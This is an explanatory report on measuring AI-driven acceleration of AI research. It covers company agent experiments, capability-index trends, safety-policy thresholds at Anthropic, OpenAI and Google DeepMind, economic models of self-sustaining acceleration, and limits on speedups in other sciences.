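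In another test, Anthropic asked Claude-powered agents to find their own methods for having a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matches what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and 100% matches what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. Those hours could run in parallel, which helps if a project has to finish soon. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

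The test of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, comes closer to measuring how well a model judges what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the AI or the human had proposed the better next step.

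The 64% figure covers only moments when the human's choice is known to have been poor, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would make the better decision in general. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would win 42% of the time if both kinds of moment were equally common. It would win half the time only if researchers chose poorly in about two thirds of all decisions. Real research also includes many decisions that are neither very good nor very bad, which neither set covers.

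The improvement over time is better evidence. On the same 129 moments, Anthropic's best model from five months earlier won only 51% of the time. A model that loses most of these comparisons can still be useful if researchers recognise its better suggestions and ignore the rest. The time this saves depends on how long the detours last, which the win rate doesn't measure.

### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

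OpenAI published a broader set of records in September 2026. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Before June, coding agents ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher.

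Agent hours are not a reliable measure of research labour, because an agent may spend them waiting, failing or trying the same thing as another agent. The agents would add 31% to OpenAI's research labour if an agent hour were worth a tenth of a human hour, and 310%, making the total 4.1 times as large, if it were worth a full human hour. Spending on AI is unreliable for the same reason, and it would also fall if a cheaper model did the same work.

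The number of experiments per person is a more direct measure of research. It rose along with the use of coding agents and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew a lot over this period, and more chips allow more experiments even without AI. Researchers may also run more experiments because each one is smaller or less carefully chosen.

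OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. The agents produced more of every type in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the total. This suggests that people keep most of the important decisions. However, OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, which gives planning less weight because a good plan may take only a paragraph while the code to test it takes a thousand lines.

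Records of computing power can mislead if they cover only one project. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with them fell by 59% in a week. Greater use of chips for other models offset about 85% of this drop, so total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. It still thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research.

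### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Transcripts of agent sessions allow a more direct estimate of task speedups because they show what a person asked for and what the agent delivered. METR and Epoch AI have used language models to make such estimates. Anthropic describes a case where an update was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, which the company says would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour workdays, that is a speedup of 8 to 12 times.

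Successful cases like this one overstate the overall speedup. A researcher might spend ten hours a week with an agent, six in sessions that produce work that would have taken 30 hours by hand and four in sessions that produce nothing. The speedup is 5 for the successful sessions but 3 for all of them. If the researcher spends the other 30 hours of the week on work that AI doesn't affect, the speedup for the whole week is 1.5.

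The companies also use AI to judge which sessions succeed, but they define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. By that standard, Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. OpenAI can count a task as successful even if a person had to step in. Someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A transcript study that ignored these interruptions would overestimate the time saved, especially if they broke the person's concentration on something else.

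### Records that would fill the gaps

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a set of metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They argue that no single metric is reliable and that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. Some of their proposals would supply exactly what the published figures lack:

| Proposed metric | What it would help to explain |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Whether more code comes from faster coding or from more hours of it |
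| Number of researchers | Whether total research labour is growing or AI is replacing staff |
| How the company distributes its compute | Whether extra experiments come from extra chips |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to computing |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | How many of AI's mistakes got past the people checking it |

Data on time use would probably help most in interpreting code volume. If Anthropic's engineers spent half their week coding in 2024 and still do, an eightfold rise in code means they code 8 times as fast. If they now spend only a quarter of their week coding, they must code 16 times as fast, and they have ten more hours in a 40-hour week for other work. Chan and colleagues consider time use harder to track than headcount, compute or spending, and suggest that outside organisations develop software to track it.

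They also recommend measuring safety research separately from research that makes AI more capable. An average speedup of 2 could mean that both go twice as fast, or that capabilities research goes three times as fast while safety research doesn't speed up at all. Other metrics concern control more than speed. For example, Chan and colleagues would worry if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work.

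Companies may not want to publish records that would help their competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some only with auditors or governments. METR had this kind of access to Anthropic in autumn 2026. It could publish its main conclusions, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for people who could see all of it. Private access can still reveal more than public reports do. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but in the private version of the same report it put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

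## Measuring the overall pace of AI progress and setting thresholds on it

Outsiders who can't see a company's private records can still test the models it releases. If AI speeds up research, capabilities should rise faster than they used to. Researchers can plot a measure of capability against time, check whether the trend has become steeper, and then ask how much of the change AI caused.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

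The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The method estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability at the same time, so a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record. Both models scored above the earlier trend, but two scores from the same month aren't enough to tell whether progress has become permanently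 faster or has made a single jump.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted one straight line to its earlier leading models and another to its later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three dates it tried for the break between the lines, so progress had apparently sped up, but by an uncertain amount.

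The highest ratio comes from placing the break at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models, released two months apart, to determine the later slope. At 15 points a year, the expected gain over two months is 2.5 points, so overestimating the newer model by 2.5 points would double the slope. Errors of this size are quite possible. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points below its estimate to 7 points above.

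The scores are uncertain partly because most benchmarks are now too easy for the best models. If a model gets every question right, we can't tell whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty. When the company varied its data and methods, the bend remained but its size changed considerably.

Epoch AI's results also depended on the choice of measure. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no change in pace. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of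 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. In spring 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have started an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

### How much of the change comes from AI

Even a clear bend in the trend is not a research speedup multiplier. People may have found a better training method, or the company may have hired more researchers and bought more chips. Problems may also have become harder, which pulls the slope down. If these effects multiply, then

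new slope ÷ old slope = effect of staff and compute × effect of harder problems × effect of AI

In the examples below, capability used to rise by 15 points a year. An effect of 1 means no change.

| New slope, in points a year | Effect of staff and compute | Effect of harder problems | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
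| 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A doubled slope could mean that AI made research twice as fast or only a third faster. In the last row, AI doubles the pace of research but the trend doesn't change, because problems have become twice as hard. This is a realistic possibility, since AI companies added staff and chips for years while capabilities rose at a fairly steady rate. A company knows how much its staff and compute have grown but has to guess how much harder the problems have become.

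Anthropic concluded that people, not AI, had caused the bend at Mythos Preview. It interviewed the staff behind the advances it could identify, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but the hardest to support publicly, because the advances are secret. Interviews about major advances could also miss small gains spread across many tasks. For example, if AI had made every experiment slightly quicker to set up, nobody would name it as the source of a particular idea.

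Mythos Preview's score in the trend also doesn't measure how much the model itself would speed up research, because any AI help in building it came from earlier models. Anthropic also relied on its staff survey, from which it had calculated that a fourfold productivity gain would not double the pace of progress.

By September, Anthropic had a few more models to compare. It found that Mythos 5.1 was above the historical trend but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, with no sign of further acceleration. This is reassuring about the months since April, but if AI was already speeding up research by April, the trend since Mythos Preview includes that speedup.

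A general index can also miss progress in the skills that matter most for research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an unreleased Anthropic system, called Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz guesses that the company gave Model 2 little training in general skills because it intended to use the model only internally.

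### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In their 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely a much larger change in the overall trend was. AI would have to make six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a two-year period ending before 2029.

The study measured progress by effective compute. To compare an older model with a newer one, forecasters had to imagine developers using only the algorithms available when the older model appeared, with about three months to adapt them to larger amounts of compute. The increase in effective compute is how many times more compute these developers would have needed to match the newer model.

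Someone also has to decide when two models perform equally well. Earlier research often compared how accurately models predict text, but this misses improvements from later stages of training, such as the training behind reasoning models. METR and the institute instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value. This covers more kinds of progress, but two reasonable panels could disagree about whether the threefold acceleration had happened.

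The participants were eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Five of the eight AI forecasters also had an advanced degree in the field or had done machine learning research.

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

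If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate would more than double, but the experts' would hardly change. Neither group expected to learn much if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

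The question did not require AI to cause the acceleration, so a sudden boom in chip production would also count. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's initial training. The answers therefore provide some evidence about faster research, but they are not estimates of a research speedup multiplier.

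The deadline was also stricter than it sounds, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. Progress could still qualify if it sped up late in that period. For example, one year at the old pace followed by a year at five times that pace would give the required six years of progress.

METR treats the results as only suggestive. The sample was small, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and participants seem to have interpreted the concepts differently. They answered soon after the release of GPT-5, before the coding agents of 2026. The two groups disagreed even more about the consequences. The experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume a threefold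 acceleration, but they still disagreed.

### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies use similar measures in their safety policies as thresholds for taking further precautions. One of their concerns is that faster AI research could help the wrong people obtain powerful AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of this risk, which includes the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

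The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (critical level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 2 | 5 | No number, only a substantial acceleration |
| Reference period | Progress without significant help from AI | 2024 | Historical rates, with no dates |
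| Evidence required | An observed or expected doubling that AI plausibly did much to cause | Generational improvements in a fifth of the time, for several months | AI use in development that has led to the acceleration |
| Main consequence | Stronger security and monitoring, and sometimes an outside review | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A review of the case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |

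Anthropic and OpenAI each have an alternative criterion that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. Anthropic's is met by AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's is met by an AI agent that does research better than the best human scientists. Google DeepMind has a separate level for AI that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

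Anthropic explains the factor of 2 in its policy with an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold.

Anthropic no longer uses the pace of 2018–2024 as its reference. To cross the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Because of the second condition, AI can more than double the pace of research without crossing the threshold. For example, if harder problems had reduced the pace without AI to 70% of its earlier peak, and AI then made research 2.5 times as fast, progress would be only 1.75 times as fast as at that peak.

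The evidence about cause can be weaker, because Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that a doubling is substantially due to automated research. It can act on a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Crossing the threshold has limited consequences at Anthropic. The policy lists precautions that the company plans to have in place, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of danger. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit Anthropic to following them if other companies don't. One firm commitment applies if a model crosses the threshold and the public version of the company's risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic must then show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer, who publishes an assessment.

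An earlier proposal, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, set the threshold at software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If better algorithms normally halve the compute needed for training each year, tripling that pace would cut it to an eighth each year. Forethought estimated that AI would have to automate more than 75% of AI research tasks to reach the threshold. Unlike Anthropic's measure, the threshold excludes growth in compute. Companies can roughly estimate how many chips a rival has, but they can't easily see its algorithms, so very fast software progress could make them more afraid of falling behind.

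### Anthropic's August 2026 finding

Anthropic applied its threshold in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covered models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company found that AI had made its research significantly faster but didn't believe its research was yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February.

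Anthropic was also less confident than before. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Anthropic had used these tests to rule out danger, since a model that could not do a research task that would take an expert a week was unlikely to be transforming AI research. By April, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview met the standard for 40 hours of expert work on two thirds of its tasks. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model can dramatically speed up research, but the company could no longer use failures as evidence that it can't.

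Anthropic's other reason for its lower confidence was early signs of acceleration. It still considered its models far from able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones, mainly because staff who used the models every day had seen where they fell short. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had left this judgement to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, and admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to show to others. Outsiders can't fully check the August conclusion either, because the company redacted many of its measures of acceleration.

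METR saw the private version of the report and much of the data behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July. The two views are closer than they sound, because Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. If the true figure was equally likely to be above or below that estimate, the chance that it was above 2 was nearly 50%.

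### Whether such thresholds can warn in time

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a possible early warning of much faster progress. In the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the company says it is most concerned about AI research feeding on itself until effective compute grows 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold within a year. If normal growth is 9-fold a year, as in the policy's example, 1,000-fold growth requires a pace only about 3.1 times normal. The danger could therefore start at a pace not much faster than the one that triggers the warning.

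Measurement delays use up some of that margin. If the pace of progress began to double every six months, a company that measured progress over the previous twelve months would not find a doubling until about month 11, when the current pace was already 3.7 times its old level. METR published its review about 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. In this example, a further delay of that length would bring the pace to about 5.7 times its old level.

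A fivefold threshold would give even less warning. At five times the pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow about 59,000-fold in a year, well inside the range that most concerns the company. OpenAI's framework also requires the speedup to last for several months. This makes a false alarm less likely, but any danger from very fast research could arrive before those months had passed.

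Companies could detect a change sooner by measuring progress over shorter periods. But over two months, an error of a few points on a capability index can look like a doubling, so they would have more false alarms. They could instead act on the probability of having crossed a threshold. A company might strengthen its security once it estimated a 20% chance that AI had doubled the pace of progress, and save more expensive measures for when it was nearly certain. If METR was right that a crossing was plausible, Anthropic's July models might well have triggered the first step.

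A threshold also has to stay in place when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the result. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable, and argued that companies should need strong reasons to relax a rule when a model is about to break it.

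Tests of new models can give earlier warning than measurements of past progress, because a company can run them before a model has contributed to any research. In the 2025 forecasting study, experts and superforecasters gave similar chances of a threefold acceleration once they assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. METR concluded that observing this ability would settle most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. A company could test for it before giving a model to its research staff, but a month-long test would use up much of the warning time.

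## Whether a speedup in AI research sustains itself

Anthropic treats a doubled pace of progress as a warning because AI research might then keep getting faster, though it might also stay twice as fast. Progress accelerates only if the multiplier keeps rising. A steady multiplier of 3 would make progress very fast, but no faster in the second year than in the first.

Keeping up a steady pace of progress takes more and more effort, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes as much research as all the earlier ones put together. A team working at a constant rate then needs twice as long for each doubling as for the one before. If AI triples the team's effort and then stops improving, every doubling takes a third of the time it would have taken, but each one still takes twice as long as the one before. Doublings come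 at regular intervals only if research effort doubles each time efficiency does, and they speed up only if effort more than doubles.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, calls the last case a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even though the company adds no people or chips. This can happen before AI does all the research, and full automation doesn't guarantee it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion might not happen if improvements became harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them.

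### Three links in a loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. With staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

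If the product is 1.2, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 1.2%, then 1.44%, and so on. If it is 0.5, the further improvements are 0.5%, then 0.25%, and soon become negligible.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and experimental compute of leading AI companies, so the return is about 1.

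They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across existing models, a 1% increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms has the same effect. In their units, this is an elasticity of 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

The remaining factor is how much research effort one extra point adds. For the product to exceed 1, a point must add more than 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

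The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers no clear speedup. If research effort has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff survey might suggest, each point added ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9%. The product of the three links is then 0.56, which is too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

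Even with a product of 0.56, the loop adds to the progress companies make by hiring people and buying chips. Each 1% improvement from outside the loop leads to further improvements of 0.56%, 0.32% and so on, for an eventual total of about 2.3%. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal without the process ever sustaining itself.

### How firm the 9% and 15% are

The factor of 4 is probably too high. It comes from employees' own estimates for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also describes only people's output, while research effort includes experimental compute. If AI multiplied labour by 4 and compute stayed the same, Greenblatt's rule of thumb would give a factor of 2.1 for research effort, or just under 5% per point. Redwood's guess that labour rose by a factor of only 1.55 would give about 1.5% per point.

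However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If research effort doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the last four points would each have added 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did.

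The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table keeps the other values fixed:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year while training compute grows four- to fivefold, the index should rise by about 25 points a year. Epoch AI has found a rise of about 14, so the tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the response of 6.5.

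The threshold would be higher than 15% if many new algorithms help only in larger training runs, because algorithms and compute would then not be interchangeable.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is best read as weak evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average between early 2025 and mid-2026.

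### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would most improve the calculation:

| Data requested | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training | How much capability better algorithms add when compute is fixed |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and how fast each is growing | Return to research |
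| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | The same, by a second method |
| Trials of how much a more capable model raises productivity | Research effort gained per point |
| AI's performance on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | The same, more directly |

METR's November pilot resembles the trials on this list. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were ten points apart on the index, the pilot's 1.8x speedup would be about 6% per point, compounded. That estimate would apply to only one task, and only to the time people spend on it.

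Figures on spending to run AI for research would be especially useful because they offer another way to estimate how much research effort increases with each extra point. Earlier work on the trade-off between better models and more computing suggests that one extra point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the old model. If a company allocates its budget well, the gain in research effort per point is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For the gain to reach 15% per point, this share would have to be about half at the upper end of the range, and at the lower end even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

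Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their research compute is used to run coding AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

The economists also want to know how well labour and experimental compute can replace each other. Randomized trials would be expensive, so they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

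### Forethought's parameter r

The research organisation Forethought studies what happens after AI has taken over AI research. It puts more weight on an acceleration driven by software alone, for which the key parameter is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

*r* is essentially the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The other two links then multiply to 1, so *r* alone determines whether progress accelerates. A return of 1 would put a fully automated company exactly on the threshold, even though the loop was well below it in 2025–26. The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

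If parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Tadepalli's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* collects estimates of *r* from several fields of software, including computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho), computer vision (Davidson and Houlden), and language models (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It also includes Tadepalli's own estimate, based mainly on the cost of running language models.

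| Evidence | Estimate of *r* | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Training of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

An *r* just above 1 makes little difference at first. If the first doubling takes six months, an *r* of 1.07 gives about 4.3 doublings in two years, compared with 4 at a constant pace. With an *r* of 1.89, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years.

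Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models. One problem is that companies added chips as well as researchers during the periods these estimates cover. If 1.89 is the return to doubling both, and labour has the exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's rule, *r* for doubling labour alone is only about 1.04.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a chance of about 50% that software alone could sustain an acceleration, about 65% for designing better chips and 80% for producing more chips. Any of these feedback loops could strengthen the others, so Forethought considers an overall acceleration even more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to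 explosive growth within six years. Part of this growth came from higher economic output, which paid for more research. Turning that money into chips takes time, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Using a single *r* means treating many copies of a weak AI as equal to a better one. Tadepalli separates the two and finds that a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI both to need less compute to run and to take over more research tasks. If AI only needs less compute, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. A company whose AI only learns new tasks has to spread the same chips over more work.

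A speedup sustains itself only if the returns to both kinds of progress exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for cheaper AI, as shown in the table, and 3.45 for AI taking over tasks. The second estimate is based on METR's time horizon, which has been doubling about every 131 days, and on the assumption that each doubling would let AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the simulations only combine uncertain published figures.

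The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly the computing needed to run AI at a given level of performance is falling. One estimate is that the computing needed for a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which covers only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies a fall of less than 10% a year. Tadepalli's model does not account for a shortage of computing for experiments.

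### How an acceleration could end

The infinite number of doublings in Forethought's formula can't happen in practice, because the later ones would take less time than training a model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if each cycle of the loop takes a fixed minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any finite date. It can still grow faster than exponentially, for example by doubling once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. Ord also notes that *r* usually measures growth in the amount of AI labour, so it may miss gains from more intelligent AI.

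An acceleration could also stop much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development it is good at and then runs out of easy gains. If two processes each use half of the training compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total efficiency gain to a factor of 2. The loop might sustain itself during the first improvements, then stall as training approaches that limit.

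Some processes also have natural limits. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient. Removing bad training data may give a large gain only once, whereas AI might keep creating new training exercises for later models.

Spurts are most likely where AI can easily check its own results, such as when it makes a program run faster without changing what the program does. Anthropic's test on training code and METR's November pilot both used such tasks, so a large speedup on them is weak evidence that research as a whole will keep accelerating.

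### Acceleration in narrow skills

The feedback loop depends only on the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues think these "narrow" capabilities may accelerate before the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. AI might become far better at software, games and mathematics, where it can check answers quickly, while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement or scarce data.

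Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be a small example of narrow progress, since it improved much more at diagnosing research problems than on the company's general index. Such progress would also distort the calibration, because research effort could rise sharply while the index hardly moved.

A narrow acceleration could still spread. An AI optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Its successors could then pick up skills that earlier models lacked the data to learn.

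## Why the attainable speedup differs between scientific fields

Even if AI research becomes self-accelerating, other sciences will not all speed up by the same factor. AI can finish a long calculation far faster than a person, but patients in a one-year drug trial still have to take the drug for a year. A field's attainable speedup therefore depends on how much of its research time is spent on work AI can do faster, rather than on waiting for processes it can't shorten.

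### What limits a field

Five features account for most of the differences:

- the share of the work that is thought or computation, which AI can speed up directly
- the waiting time of experiments, such as the days a cell culture needs to grow
- the cost of checking a result, which is low for a computer program and high for a cancer treatment
- the supply of data and equipment
- minimum times set by law or ethics, such as the stages of testing before a company may sell a drug

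In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help a field if everything else stayed the same. In particle physics it might not help much, because theorists already have more ideas than they can test with the data from today's accelerators. Smarter theorists might mainly help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

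Some of these limits loosen with time. For example, AI might help biologists develop a test on cells that replaces a slower one on live animals. A field's attainable speedup can therefore be higher over twenty years than over two.

### Two illustrative cases

Both of these cases use invented figures and Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the whole.

Suppose a mathematics project takes 100 weeks, 95 of them spent thinking, calculating and writing. If AI makes that work 20 times faster, it takes 4.75 weeks. The other 5 weeks don't change, so the whole project takes 9.75 weeks, which is about 10 times faster.

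A new drug might take 12 years to develop, with 4 years of laboratory work and 8 years of trials. If AI makes the laboratory work 10 times faster but doesn't change the trials, development takes 8.4 years, which is only 1.4 times faster.

If AI did its share of the work instantly, the speedups would be 20 and 1.5. Cutting the trials from 8 years to 6 would raise the drug's speedup from 1.4 to 1.9, more than any further improvement in the laboratory could.

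### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists don't need experiments on patients or materials, and a computer can check their proofs. Checking used to be slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After about four years, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014. AI can now write computer-checkable proofs itself, including proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

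People still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the theorem they had in mind. That usually takes much less time than checking a long proof by hand.

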